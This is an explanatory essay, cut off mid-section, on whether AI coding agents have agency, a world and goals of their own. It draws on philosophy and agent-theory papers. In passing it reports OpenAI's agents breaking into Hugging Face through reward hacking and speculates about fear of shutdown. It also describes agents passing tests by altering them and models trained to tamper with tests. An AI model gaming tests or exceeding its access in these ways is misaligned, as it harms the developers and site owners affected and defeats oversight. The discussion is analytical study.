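# Does an AI agent with persistent tools and test feedback live in a world? Agency, autonomy and self-directed goals

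## What does a coding agent in a persistent environment do?

A coding agent is a software system that writes and repairs computer programs. It reads and edits files, runs commands, and uses the results to choose its next step. Two widely used examples are OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The files keep their state from one action to the next, and automatic tests show whether a change worked. People therefore describe coding agents in words otherwise used for animals and people. They say that an agent explores, guesses, and wants the test to pass. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about what a system must have for those words to be literally true, but there is much less dispute about how a coding agent works.

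### The loop

A coding agent is built around a language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text likely to follow it. The model processes text as tokens, short pieces represented as whole numbers. What it learned in training is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. On its own, a language model only returns text, so it cannot open a file.

A second piece of software, the harness, turns the text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The harness combines the user's request, standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the working folder into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model can answer with a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command in this folder". The harness then runs the command, adds the output to the prompt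 and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model answers with an ordinary message to the user. A single request may lead to hundreds of tool calls before that message.

The model retains nothing between these queries. Codex resends the whole history each time, so every new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. The history can't grow forever, because each model has a context window, a maximum number of input and output tokens combined for one query. When the history passes a set length, the harness compacts it by replacing the full record with a shorter substitute.

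Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, write this loop in the standard notation of sequential decision-making. Leaving out their symbol for the underlying model, it comes to two lines:

aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ)

mₜ₊₁ = μ(mₜ, oₜ, aₜ)

At step t the agent receives an observation o, such as an error message, and has a memory m. The policy π, which in a coding agent is carried out by the model, maps o and m to an action a. The function μ builds the next memory from the old memory, the observation and the action. The harness does most of this by appending text, summarising it or fetching it from files. Ali and colleagues add that a tool action also changes the state s of the environment, so the next state depends on the present one and on what the agent did. The agent never receives s itself, only o, which is whatever part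 of the state a command printed.

For a coding agent, the most useful observations come from a test suite, a collection of small programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. In *StaminaBench*, Sobal, Yang and colleagues (2026) had agents build a web server and then alter it through up to 100 successive change requests, with two retries per request. A run ended at the first request the agent could not get right. Agents that were shown the specific mismatch after a failure got through several times as many requests as agents that were told only that tests had failed. The strongest of the seven models averaged 57 requests with the detailed feedback and 10.7 without it, and the runner-up averaged 39.4 and 2.8. The choice of harness made up to a sixfold difference for the same model, so it is hard to credit the results to the model alone.

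### What lasts and what does not

If a coding agent edits a file at step 12, the edit is still there at step 13 and the following week. The project's version history, which programmers keep with a tool called git, also persists, and an agent can read in it what people changed long before it started. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code starts each session by loading project instructions written by people and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of a memory file that it writes itself. It also saves a log of every message and tool result to disk, but it starts a new session without that history unless someone resumes the old session.

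A coding agent's weights ordinarily don't change while it works. When a failed test shows that a guess was wrong, the correction exists as text in the context window. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a model that a company has a new chief executive. The model can use the fact for the rest of the session, but not when the next user asks. The agent also loses any text that nobody saves to a file when the session ends, and it loses some sooner, since compaction can drop detailed instructions from early in a conversation.

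Whoever builds the harness decides how much persists. One of Martin Monperrus's experimental agents keeps a Python interpreter running, so variables and loaded data remain available between calls. Another can search its past sessions, which appear as files in a folder. A third keeps only a short diary entry for each step and solves fewer tasks as a result.

Large services separate the parts further. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the company's hosted agents as a log of events, a harness and a sandbox (the closed-off computer where commands run). The service can replace the harness or the sandbox without losing the log. If a sandbox fails, the model receives a failed tool call and can ask for a new one. If a harness crashes, another reads the log and continues from the last event. The harness passes a name and an input to each tool and gets a string of text back, with no information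 about whether the tool connects to a server, a phone or an emulated games console. One of Monperrus's prototypes works on a distant machine through tools that look local, and the model has no information that the machine is elsewhere.

### The assigned agent

In an invented case, a British shop keeps its order system in a repository, a folder of code with its version history. One function converts typed dates into stored ones. A test gives this function the string 03/04/2026, which in Britain means 3 April, and the test fails. A developer types, "Fix the failing date-parsing test."

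1. The agent runs the test. The error text shows that the test expected 3 April and got 4 March.
2. It searches for the function and reads it. The code tries two formats in turn, month first and then day first, and keeps the first one that works.
3. The model writes down a guess: 03/04 comes out as 4 March because the month-first format succeeds before the other gets a try. This is a hypothesis, and it has a consequence that the failing test does not cover. The date 25/04/2026 should come out right, because there is no twenty-fifth month and the first format must fail on it.
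4. The agent runs the function on 25/04/2026 and gets 25 April. Any other result would have counted against the guess.
5. It edits the file so that the day-first format comes first.
6. It reruns the test, which passes, then the rest of the suite, which also passes. The model writes a message to the developer and the loop ends.

So far, saying that the agent guesses means only that the model produced a sentence stating a guess and that the next command fitted it. The hypothesis appears in step 3, and the agent tests it in step 4. It is less clear whether step 6 also tests a hypothesis. Monperrus has built an agent that must label every command with its purpose. Under that scheme, the same test command counts as testing a hypothesis when the agent expects a particular failure, but as verification when the agent is confirming finished work. A list of commands alone would not show which purpose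 the test served.

The developer set the goal, and whoever wrote the test had already defined success. Finding the function, explaining the error and trying out 25 April were subgoals that the agent adopted only because they served the repair.

The harness ends the loop when the model returns a message without a tool call, even if the test still fails. The passing test matters because the developer asked for it. In the goal-based loops described in Anthropic's *Getting started with loops*, the user states a condition explicitly, and a second model checks it whenever the first tries to stop, sending it back to work until the condition holds or it reaches a limit on turns. In both cases a person has chosen the condition, but it is narrower than what the person wants, since the model could also make the test pass by changing the expected date inside it.

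### The unassigned agent

Suppose the same model and harness were running in the same repository, as it was before the repair, but with no task. Someone would still have to send an opening message, because the loop begins with an input. They would write only that the agent has access to the repository and may use the session as it chooses.

The agent lists some folders and opens a file of orders that the shop exported on 31 March 2026. The orders should all date from January to March, but some are dated June, September and November. No test covers this file. The model writes a question about how an order can be dated later than the file that contains it. One possible answer is that the import swapped the day and the month. If so, every impossible date must fall on the first, second or third of its month, because that number is really the month: January, February or March. An order dated 17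 September, for example, would disprove this. The agent writes a short script to look for such an order, finds none, records the result in a notes file and stops.

It has found the same defect. It has also done much the same kind of reasoning, since both agents make a guess, work out a consequence and run a command that could have refuted it. The differences lie elsewhere:

| | Assigned agent | Unassigned agent |
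|---|---|---|
| Opening message | A task | Access to the repository, no task |
| Where the question comes from | A failing test and a developer's request | An oddity in a file that the agent happened to open |
| Who designs the final check | Whoever wrote the test | The agent |
| What counts as success | The test passes | An answer to the question, whether yes or no |
| When to stop | When the developer's condition holds | No condition from outside |
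| Who is waiting for the result | The developer | Nobody |

Everything else is the same, including the formula, which has no term for a goal. The developer's request enters as the first observation, while the unassigned agent's question enters memory as text the model produced a step earlier. Both reach π as text, so the formula alone gives no reason to call one of them the agent's own.

Real systems also fall between the two cases. Researchers at Anthropic built an agent that writes property-based tests, which check a general rule on many inputs instead of checking one worked example. One such rule is that formatting a date and parsing it again should return the same date. The researchers told the agent to find rules like this by reading the code and its comments, so the agent chose which rules to test within a kind of question that people had set.

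### Four classic properties of agents

Computer scientists argued about what counts as an agent long before they had language models. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, listed four properties that many researchers still use. A system has autonomy if it operates without direct intervention by humans or others and has some control over its actions and internal state. It has social ability if it interacts with other agents, possibly human, through some kind of communication language. It has reactivity if it perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time. It has pro-activeness if it does more than respond and takes the initiative in pursuing goals.

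The assigned agent arguably has all four. It works through many steps without help, exchanges messages with the developer, changes course when it reads an error message and tries 25 April without being asked. The unassigned agent arguably has them too. Only pro-activeness might separate the two agents, and only if "initiative" includes choosing what to pursue as well as how to pursue it, which the definition leaves open. Product language does not settle this. Anthropic's guide to loops uses "proactive" for an agent that starts on a schedule or in response to an event with no person present, but a person has written its prompt, set its schedule and must eventually switch it off.

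Autonomy is in doubt for both agents. Bădică and colleagues argue that a language model's reliance on prompts makes it harder to credit such systems with genuine autonomy. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, accepts partial autonomy and emphasizes the pursuit of goals: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". On this view, the new systems work out a course of action while running, whereas older software followed a policy that its designers had fixed beforehand. This distinguishes a coding agent from most programs, but it does not separate the assigned agent from the unassigned one, because Foster allows a user to supply the goal in ordinary language.

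The older definitions are also broad. Wooldridge and Jennings offered their four properties as a weak notion of agency, which a "UNIX-like software process" could meet, alongside a stronger notion that involves belief and intention. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, tried to distinguish agents from programs more sharply. They define an autonomous agent as part of an environment that it senses and acts on over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in a way that affects what it senses later. This excludes a payroll program, which runs once and whose output does not normally change its later input, but they acknowledge that it includes a thermostat. "Its own agenda" is a weaker condition than it sounds, because they count goals that another agent has designed in. They also write that software agents "live" in operating systems and databases, putting the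 verb in quotation marks.

That leaves three questions, which need separate answers. Is a coding agent an agent in any sense that a thermostat is not? Are its goals its own when a developer types them in, or when the model writes them unprompted? And does it have a world, or does it only exchange text with a harness?

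## When is an environment a world for the one acting in it?

People say that a fish lives in a pond, but not that a stone on the bottom does. When Franklin and Graesser wrote that software agents "live" in operating systems, they could have meant any of four things. The first is causal embedding, which means that the agent's actions make lasting changes that affect the agent in turn. The second is a continuing stream of experience, so that what happens today alters how the agent behaves months later. The third is a world model, an internal representation that predicts how the environment will respond to the agent's actions. The fourth is that things in the environment matter to the agent, which philosophers often call care or concern.

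An agent can have some of these properties without the others. The assigned agent, which was told to fix the shop's failing date test, plainly has causal embedding, but whether it has the other three is harder to establish.

### Causal embedding

A folder of code may be substantial enough to be someone's world if virtual objects are real. In *The Virtual and the Real*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2018) argues that they are real digital objects rather than fictions. A digital object is a pattern of physical states inside a computer, and it makes things happen. In an interview, ISPR's *David Chalmers on VR and AI* (2019), Chalmers cites the philosopher Samuel Alexander's principle that to be real is to have causal powers.

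Chalmers's book *Reality+* adds further conditions. According to a review in The Philosophers' Magazine, Chalmers asks five questions of any object: whether it exists, has causal powers, is independent of our minds, is as it seems, and is a genuine thing of its kind. The shop's date function does well on all five. It exists as stored charges on a disk. It puts orders in the wrong month, regardless of what anyone believes or what the model has written about it. It is as it seems, because its text is all there is to it, and it is a genuine date parser, though a faulty one.

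It is harder to settle whether other things in the repository are genuine. Chalmers holds that a virtual calculator is a real calculator because it really calculates. The games researcher Juul (2019), in *Virtual Reality*, objects that virtual things, even the most detailed virtual car, implement their source material only selectively. The date function is like the calculator, since it copies nothing outside the computer. But test suites often contain stand-ins. Suppose the shop's tests replace the bank with a few lines of code that always return "payment accepted". This is a selective implementation in Juul's sense. The code is real, but it is a poor guide to the bank, and an agent that concluded from it that payments never fail would be wrong about the shop.

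In *Précis of Reality+*, Chalmers defines a virtual world as an interactive, computer-generated environment, and reserves "virtual reality" for environments that are also immersive. A repository with tools for acting on it roughly fits the definition of a virtual world. Chalmers also argues that people could live meaningful lives in a virtual world, because life in a sufficiently rich one would be about as valuable as life on a newly terraformed planet, which would be about as valuable as ordinary life. This argument concerns people, who already have lives to live. It removes the objection that a coding agent has no world because its surroundings are unreal, but it gives no reason to think that the agent is the sort of thing that has a world.

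The assigned agent meets this condition, since its edits last and its trial run could have refuted its guess. A thermostat also meets it, because it switches on the heating and the warmer room changes its next reading. Causal embedding is necessary for living in a world, but it is far too common to be sufficient.

### A continuing stream of experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, ask for much more. Both work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to obtain a reward. They use "experience" to mean the data an agent generates by interacting with its environment, without implying that the agent feels anything.

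"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that AI systems have learned mostly from what people wrote, and that this supply is nearly exhausted in mathematics, coding and science. It gives AlphaProof as an example of an alternative. The program started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs, which people had built up over many years, then generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system. The paper also argues from history. An agent trained only on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. To get past either explanation, people had to make hypotheses, run experiments and look at the results.

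Silver and Sutton set four requirements for agents that learn from experience. The agents inhabit long streams of experience instead of short episodes. Their actions and observations are grounded in the environment, not only in conversation with people. Their rewards come from the effects of their actions, whereas today's systems often depend on a person's judgement made in advance. They plan and reason about experience in ways that aren't limited to human thinking.

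The assigned agent comes closest on actions and observations, because it runs code and reads the results. Silver and Sutton cite coding as a field where systems increasingly learn this way.

The answer on rewards is mixed. An expert who approved the agent's edit without running it would be judging it in advance. A test is better grounded because it measures an effect of the edit. It doesn't matter much that a person wrote the test, because Silver and Sutton also accept a user's report that a cake tasted good, which is an effect of what the agent did. But a passing test is only a proxy for what the shop needs, and a count of misdated parcels would be a closer one. Also, developers can use test results as rewards when they train a model, but no algorithm is training the assigned agent to pass more tests while it works.

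The agent also reasons about experience on a small scale, as when it tried out 25 April. But it reasoned in English, and Silver and Sutton think human language is highly unlikely to be the best medium for thought.

The agent falls shortest on the stream of experience. Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that little or no information typically carries over from one episode to the next, but coding agents now carry some over in files. In a footnote, they also count adaptation "by any means" as learning, including adaptation within the context as well as changes to the weights. By that standard, the assigned agent learned something when it ran the trial date, and it could pass the lesson on to later episodes by writing "this shop puts the day first" in its memory file.

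A short note is still far from what they describe. Their examples include a health assistant that tracks a person's sleep and activity for months and adjusts its advice to the trend. Its goal extends far into the future of the stream, whereas the assigned agent's goal ends when the model sends its final message.

It is also hard to say whose stream it would be. A person with severe amnesia who relies on a diary still has one body and one set of habits, and goes through one series of events. A coding agent's closest equivalent to habits is its model's weights, which may be in use in thousands of unrelated repositories at once. In the shop's case, the continuous history belongs to the repository, which people and several different agents may all have changed. Engineers could instead keep one agent on one repository for years with a memory that grows, and such an agent would come much nearer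 to having a stream of its own.

### A world model

An agent with a long history might still only react. To take later consequences into account when it acts, it seems to need some way to predict them. Researchers disagree about what to call a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, a 2026 overview, notes that people have applied the term to models of how an environment changes, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together.

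Researchers have also disagreed about whether an agent needs an internal model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, because a robot can look again instead of consulting a stored description. Coding agents often look again, rereading a file before editing it or rerunning a test to see whether it passes now. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that is good at a wide enough range of goals must also have an internal model.

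Their environment consists of states and actions. Write P for the probability that a particular action, taken in a particular state, leads to a particular next state. They assume that:

- there are finitely many states and at least two actions;
- the probabilities stay the same over time;
- some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other;
- the agent observes the full state, and always takes the same action given the same history and goal.

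A simple goal is to bring about some state now, at the next step, or eventually. Simple goals can be chained, to be achieved in order, and chains can be joined by "or". The depth n of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest chain. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any policy could achieve.

Given all this, anyone who can query the agent's policy can calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

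|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The error shrinks as the agent handles deeper goals or fails less often. For an event with a true probability of 0.9 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.14 at depth 11 and 0.045 at depth 101.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a test is flaky, passing on the same code with probability 0.7 and failing otherwise. Someone who wants to recover this number from an agent's choices alone can give the agent a goal with two alternatives: press key A and then get at most k passes in ten runs, or press key B and then get more than k. The first key press commits the agent to one alternative. When k is 6, the chance of more than six passes is 0.65, so a perfect agent presses B. When k is 7, the chance of at most seven passes is 0.62, so it presses A. The switch at 7 out of 10 gives the estimate 0.7. An imperfect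 agent may switch a little early or late, which is why δ appears in the bound. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome yields a complete model of the environment.

The result depends on goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues also consider myopic agents, which are optimal only for outcomes that must follow immediately from their first action. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely it is to succeed. They prove that useful bounds on the probabilities can't be derived from its policy, so a myopic agent such as a thermostat can do its job without a world model.

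Real agents usually fail completely at some goals, which makes δ equal to 1 and the bound uninformative. Richens and colleagues tested this case in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. All their trained agents failed completely at some goals, but a simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. That error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

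A repository is messier than the environments the original theorem assumes. One command can delete the only copy of a file, so the agent can't always return to an earlier state. Other programmers change the code while the agent works, and the agent sees only what its commands print. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to partially observed environments, provided the failure rate is below one half. Cifuentes also shows that, for deterministic agents in fully observed environments, goals with just two alternatives are enough, so the agent can be far less general than the original theorem assumed.

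In the extension to partial observation, goals concern the true state of the environment, and an agent can reach such a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concern observations instead, an agent can be optimal and know nothing of the underlying world. This difference matters for coding agents. "Store the right dates" is a goal about the state of the shop's system, while "Get the test to print 'passed'" is a goal about an observation. An agent could in principle be perfect at goals of the second kind with no model of the orders.

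Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the assumption that an agent is about equally good at everything. They prove that if a deterministic policy is suboptimal and considers only the present state, it will exceed any promised limit on its failure rate for some sufficiently deep goal. Coding agents also use their history, so the proof doesn't strictly cover them, but the paper's remedy, which is to examine one transition at a time, is still useful. If an agent does well on goals whose success depends on a single transition, it must have an accurate model of that transition, with an error of the order of 1/n plus a term proportional to δ. In the paper's web-task examples, success may depend entirely on logging in or submitting a checkout form, so an agent can succeed while being quite wrong about the rest of the site. The procedure needs the transition's true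 probability as an input, so people can use it to audit an agent only in an environment they already understand.

*Agentic Cognitive Depth*, a 2026 paper on evaluating AI agents, describes the world models of today's agents as partial and usually spread over prompts, weights, tools and controller code, where they are hard to inspect or update. The assigned agent's weights hold the fact that there is no twenty-fifth month, while its context window holds the order in which the function tries its formats. The agent may have reliable expectations about the test runner and none about the courier who collects the parcels. Experiments can test how well agents build such a model from nothing in a game they have never seen.

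The theorem would not settle whether an agent has a world even if every assumption held. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. In their formalism, the goal is an input to the policy, along with the history, and the agent must do well whichever goal it receives. The same model would therefore serve to make the test pass or to make it fail, so an agent could predict everything that would happen in the repository and still be indifferent to the outcome.

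### Concern

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word Umwelt for the surroundings as they matter to a particular organism. His best-known example, in *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), is the female tick. She has no eyes, but her light-sensitive skin guides her to the tip of a twig, where she waits. When she senses butyric acid, which mammals give off from their skin, she lets go. If she lands on something hairy, the touch sets her crawling, and when she reaches a warm, bare patch she bores in and drinks. The tick's Umwelt consists of these few signals, each of which prompts an action, and includes none of the colours, birdsong or other animals in the meadow around her.

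One can make a similar list for the assigned agent. Error messages, file contents and test results affect what it does, while server noise and customers' annoyance never reach it. But this selectivity isn't enough to show that anything matters to the agent. A smoke detector is selective too, and nobody thinks that smoke matters to it. Uexküll insisted that the tick was a subject and not a machine. The acid means something to the tick because it signals the meal its eggs depend on.

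Martin Heidegger discussed Uexküll's work in lectures in 1929–30, where he called the stone worldless, the animal poor in world, and the human being world-forming. In *Being and Time* (1927), he had called the human case being-in-the-world. He meant that people find themselves among things that are for something, rather than being contained in the world as water is in a glass. To a carpenter at work, a hammer is primarily for driving nails, and only secondarily an object with a certain weight. The nails are for fastening boards, and the boards are for keeping out the weather. All of this is for the sake of someone's having a place to live, and would have no point otherwise.

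The shop has the same kind of chain. The test is for checking the function, the function is for dating orders, the orders are for keeping the business going, and the business is for the sake of the shopkeeper's life as a shopkeeper. The assigned agent does useful work near the beginning of this chain, but no part of the chain is for the agent's sake.

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus used Heidegger's account to criticize artificial intelligence. The programs of the time represented the world as a large stock of facts with rules for using them. Dreyfus argued that the hard part, which they left out, was determining which facts are relevant when something changes. If a program needs rules for relevance, it will need further rules for applying those. People seldom face this problem, because their bodies, skills and concerns have already made some things stand out and left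 the rest in the background. In a 2007 paper on why "Heideggerian AI" had failed, Dreyfus made a similar objection to Brooks's robots, which did without internal models but responded only to fixed features of their surroundings. He thought a machine that shared our sense of what is significant would need something very like a human body, with human needs and pleasures.

Dreyfus's argument was partly a prediction about competence, and that prediction has held up poorly, at least in programming. A coding agent has no body, no needs and no hand-written rules of relevance, yet it picks out the one relevant function in a large repository. A defender of Dreyfus can answer that the model learned its sense of relevance from text written by people who did have concerns. That may be true, but it would mean that a system can judge relevance well without concerns of its own, so competence is no longer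 evidence that a system cares about anything.

John Haugeland, a philosopher who learned much from Dreyfus, put the complaint more bluntly when he wrote in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979) that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't "give a damn". To follow an ordinary story, a reader has to see why someone would be ashamed of a remark or proud of a refusal. Haugeland thought that only a being that cares about who it is could see this, and that giving a computer more facts would not be enough.

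There is a strong case that the failing test matters only to the developer and not to the assigned agent. Had the developer typed "make this test fail", the same model would presumably have searched, guessed and edited just as persistently. If the developer types "never mind", the agent stops. If the agent fails, the shop has wrong dates, but the agent is no worse off, and its next session starts as it would have anyway.

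Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, contrast a bacterium, which keeps adjusting to its surroundings in order to survive, with AI systems, which optimise outcomes that someone else has specified. They also hold that language models cannot learn from real-time experience. This fits a chatbot better than a coding agent, since detailed feedback clearly helped the agents that Sobal and colleagues tested, but it doesn't affect their point that someone else specifies the outcomes. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, similarly separate "agentic" software, which gives an impression of pursuing goals, from "agential" systems, which produce and maintain themselves, and they count only organisms as agential at present.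 Whether concern has to come from self-maintenance is a large, separate question.

### Could functional relevance be enough?

The best reply on the agent's behalf is that mattering to a system is nothing more than being relevant to it in the right way, so concern is not a further requirement. On this view, a smell matters to a tick in that it changes what the tick does next, in a way that fits the rest of the tick's behaviour. A failing test affects the assigned agent in the same way. It determines which files the agent opens, makes 25 April worth trying, and usually keeps the agent working when it could have stopped.

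Chalmers uses an argument of this shape about physics. Photons are whatever plays the role of photons, so if we live in a simulation in which digital entities play that role, photons are digital entities, and they are no less real for it. He doesn't apply it to concern in the *Précis*, but someone could:

1. Mattering is whatever plays the mattering role.
2. In a coding agent, test results play that role.
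3. So test results matter to a coding agent.

Even someone who accepts premise 1 has reason to doubt premise 2, because the role is much richer in animals. What matters to an animal still matters after an interruption, competes with other things that matter, and can lead the animal to give up other things for it. A hungry dog stays hungry whatever it is told, but one sentence in the prompt gives the assigned agent its interest in the test and another takes it away. Employees also change tasks when told to, but an accountant who is handed a different ledger still wants to be paid and to be thought competent. A model might have something comparable underneath its instructions, since training on many programming tasks could leave it with a general tendency to prefer working code, whatever the prompt asks for.

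Experiments could show whether a failing test matters to the agent itself or only to the developer. Researchers could keep the repository the same and vary only the instruction, to see whether the agent still attends to the failing test when nobody has mentioned it, or when the task is to make it fail. They could also interrupt the repair with another job and see whether the agent returns to it unprompted, or make the repair interfere with something else the agent has been pursuing. If the test's influence vanished with the instruction every time, we could fairly conclude that the test matters to the developer and that the agent is only carrying out the developer's wishes. If the influence persisted and the agent had to weigh it against other things, premise 2 would be much better supported.

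No experiment of this kind can establish premise 1. Someone who thinks that mattering requires a stake may hold that a system without one could never play the whole role. This is a testable claim, which Dreyfus made about relevance. Or they may hold that two systems could behave exactly alike while only one of them had anything to lose. They then need to explain what losing is, because the answer changes which systems have worlds. If losing means suffering, it is uncertain whether even the tick has a world, because nobody knows whether ticks feel anything. If it means ceasing to exist, the tick has a world, but a coding agent that an engineer can restart from a log does not. If falling short of one's own goal is enough, a coding agent could have a world without being alive or feeling anything, provided that some of its goals really are its own.

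## Is adjusting behaviour to reach a goal enough for agency?

A coding agent can fall short of its own goal only if it has goals. One simple test, based only on behaviour, is that a system has a goal if it acts to bring about some outcome and acts differently when the old way would no longer work. A thermostat seems to pass this test. It turns the heating on in a cold room and off in a warm one, and it compensates if someone opens a window. Anyone who judges agency by behaviour has to explain what the thermostat lacks or accept it as a very simple agent.

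### The intentional stance

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, one uses the system's material state and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that the system will do what it was built to do, which is how people predict an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, one treats the system as having beliefs and desires and predicts that it will do what it ought to do given them. Dennett held that having beliefs and goals is nothing more than being a system about which one can make many reliable predictions from the intentional stance.

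The strategy seems to apply to anything. Dennett's own example was a lectern, which one could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wanting to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone already knew that, so the beliefs and desires add nothing. They add very little for a thermostat, because "it closes a switch below 20 degrees" covers nearly everything it does. Dennett was still willing to credit thermostats with something like beliefs, and thought they differed from people in degree.

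Dennett also argued that the patterns are real, and not just a convenience for observers who know too little physics. Martians who could predict the movement of every particle on Earth would foresee the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker orders some shares. But if they never thought in terms of beliefs and desires, they would miss that many other movements would have placed the same order.

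The assigned agent, which a developer told to fix a failing date test, shows a pattern of this kind. Hardly anyone could predict which of a dozen possible commands it will use next to print the date function. But someone who assumes that it wants the test to pass can predict that it will read the function before editing it, rerun the test afterwards, and try something else if the test still fails. The design stance helps much less here than it did with the thermostat, because knowing how the harness runs tool calls doesn't let anyone predict which file the agent will open.

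The philosopher Raphaël Millière applied Dennett's test to AI agents in 2026, during an argument over how to describe a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. According to Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had told the story as a drama about three successive bot "civilizations". The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) warned against such language, pointing out that OpenAI's investigation had found reward hacking and extreme persistence, and nothing to do with emotion or mortality. (Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the people who set the task did not intend.)

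A description passes Dennett's test if it yields correct predictions, including predictions about what the agents would have done in other circumstances. If the agents broke into the site because they wanted a higher score, we would expect them to leave it alone when nothing there could affect their score. If they broke in because they feared being shut down, we would expect their behaviour to change in response to a credible promise to keep them running, but not in response to a change in the scoring. Experiments could distinguish these explanations. They would also test the description "reward hacking", which ascribes a goal to the agents too, though a less dramatic one.

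### Would it act differently if its actions had other effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

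Their worked example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. The mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. Suppose an experimenter then changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and gives the mouse enough rounds to find out. Choosing left now gets the cheese with probability 0.70, so a mouse that wants cheese will start choosing left. It will also switch to the left if the cheese stays where it was and the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips.

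For the assigned agent, the equivalent is to change what the test rewards. In the original case, the test accepts 3 April as the reading of 03/04/2026, and the agent puts the day-first format first. Suppose someone rewrites the test before the agent starts, so that it passes only if the function rejects any date that could be read in two ways. Putting the day-first format first no longer produces a pass. The error text now shows that the function returned 4 March when it should have rejected the date, so the agent would very probably write a check for ambiguous dates instead. A system that put the day-first format first whatever the test required would suit the original test by accident, like the rock.

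A thermostat fails the same test. If an engineer replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. But Kenton and colleagues do count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process adapts to the effects of its actions, but the finished policy is generally frozen and does not adapt.

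| System | What someone changes | Does it adapt while running? | Would its making have gone differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock in a pipe | The pipe is wider | No | No |
| Thermostat | The heater now cools | No | Yes, if the designers had known |
| Frozen game-playing policy | The rules of the game | Generally not | Yes, if trained on the new rules |
| Assigned agent | What the test accepts | Yes, once it reads the new error | Yes, if training had rewarded something else |

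Whether the assigned agent adapts during its run depends on what "policy" means. The model's weights are fixed, like those of the game-playing policy, so if the weights alone are the policy, nothing adapts during the repair. But the agent chooses its next edit using both its weights and everything in its context window, so if the policy includes the context, it changes when the agent reads the new error. Kenton and colleagues let their mouse learn from earlier rounds in the same grid, and a cycle of editing and testing can count as a round. On this reading, a coding agent is an agent in a sense that an ordinary thermostat isn't, though a thermostat that detected the room getting colder and reversed its switch would also qualify.

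Adaptation through training is slower and can lead to different behaviour. Suppose a company trains a model on thousands of repairs and rewards every passing test, including tests that passed because the model had altered them. The resulting model might well tamper with tests in the shop's repository, even though the developer would hate it. The explanation would have to come from what training rewarded, since nothing in the present task rewards tampering. Kenton and colleagues draw the general lesson that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that made them.

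The definition also lets us distinguish a subgoal from a final goal. The mouse cares which square it lands on only because the cheese may be there. If an experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese, the mouse should stop responding to how slippery the ice is. One could do something similar with the assigned agent by telling it that a person will now check the dates by hand and that nobody will look at the test. If the agent then stops adjusting its work to what the test accepts, passing the test was a subgoal.

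The procedure is guaranteed to give the right answer only under strong assumptions, including that every agent chooses the best available policy in every situation. Real coding agents misread errors and make bad edits, so an agent that fails to adapt may lack the ability rather than the goal.

### Measuring goal-directedness

A yes-or-no definition cannot account for an agent that pursues a goal only intermittently. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn Dennett's idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

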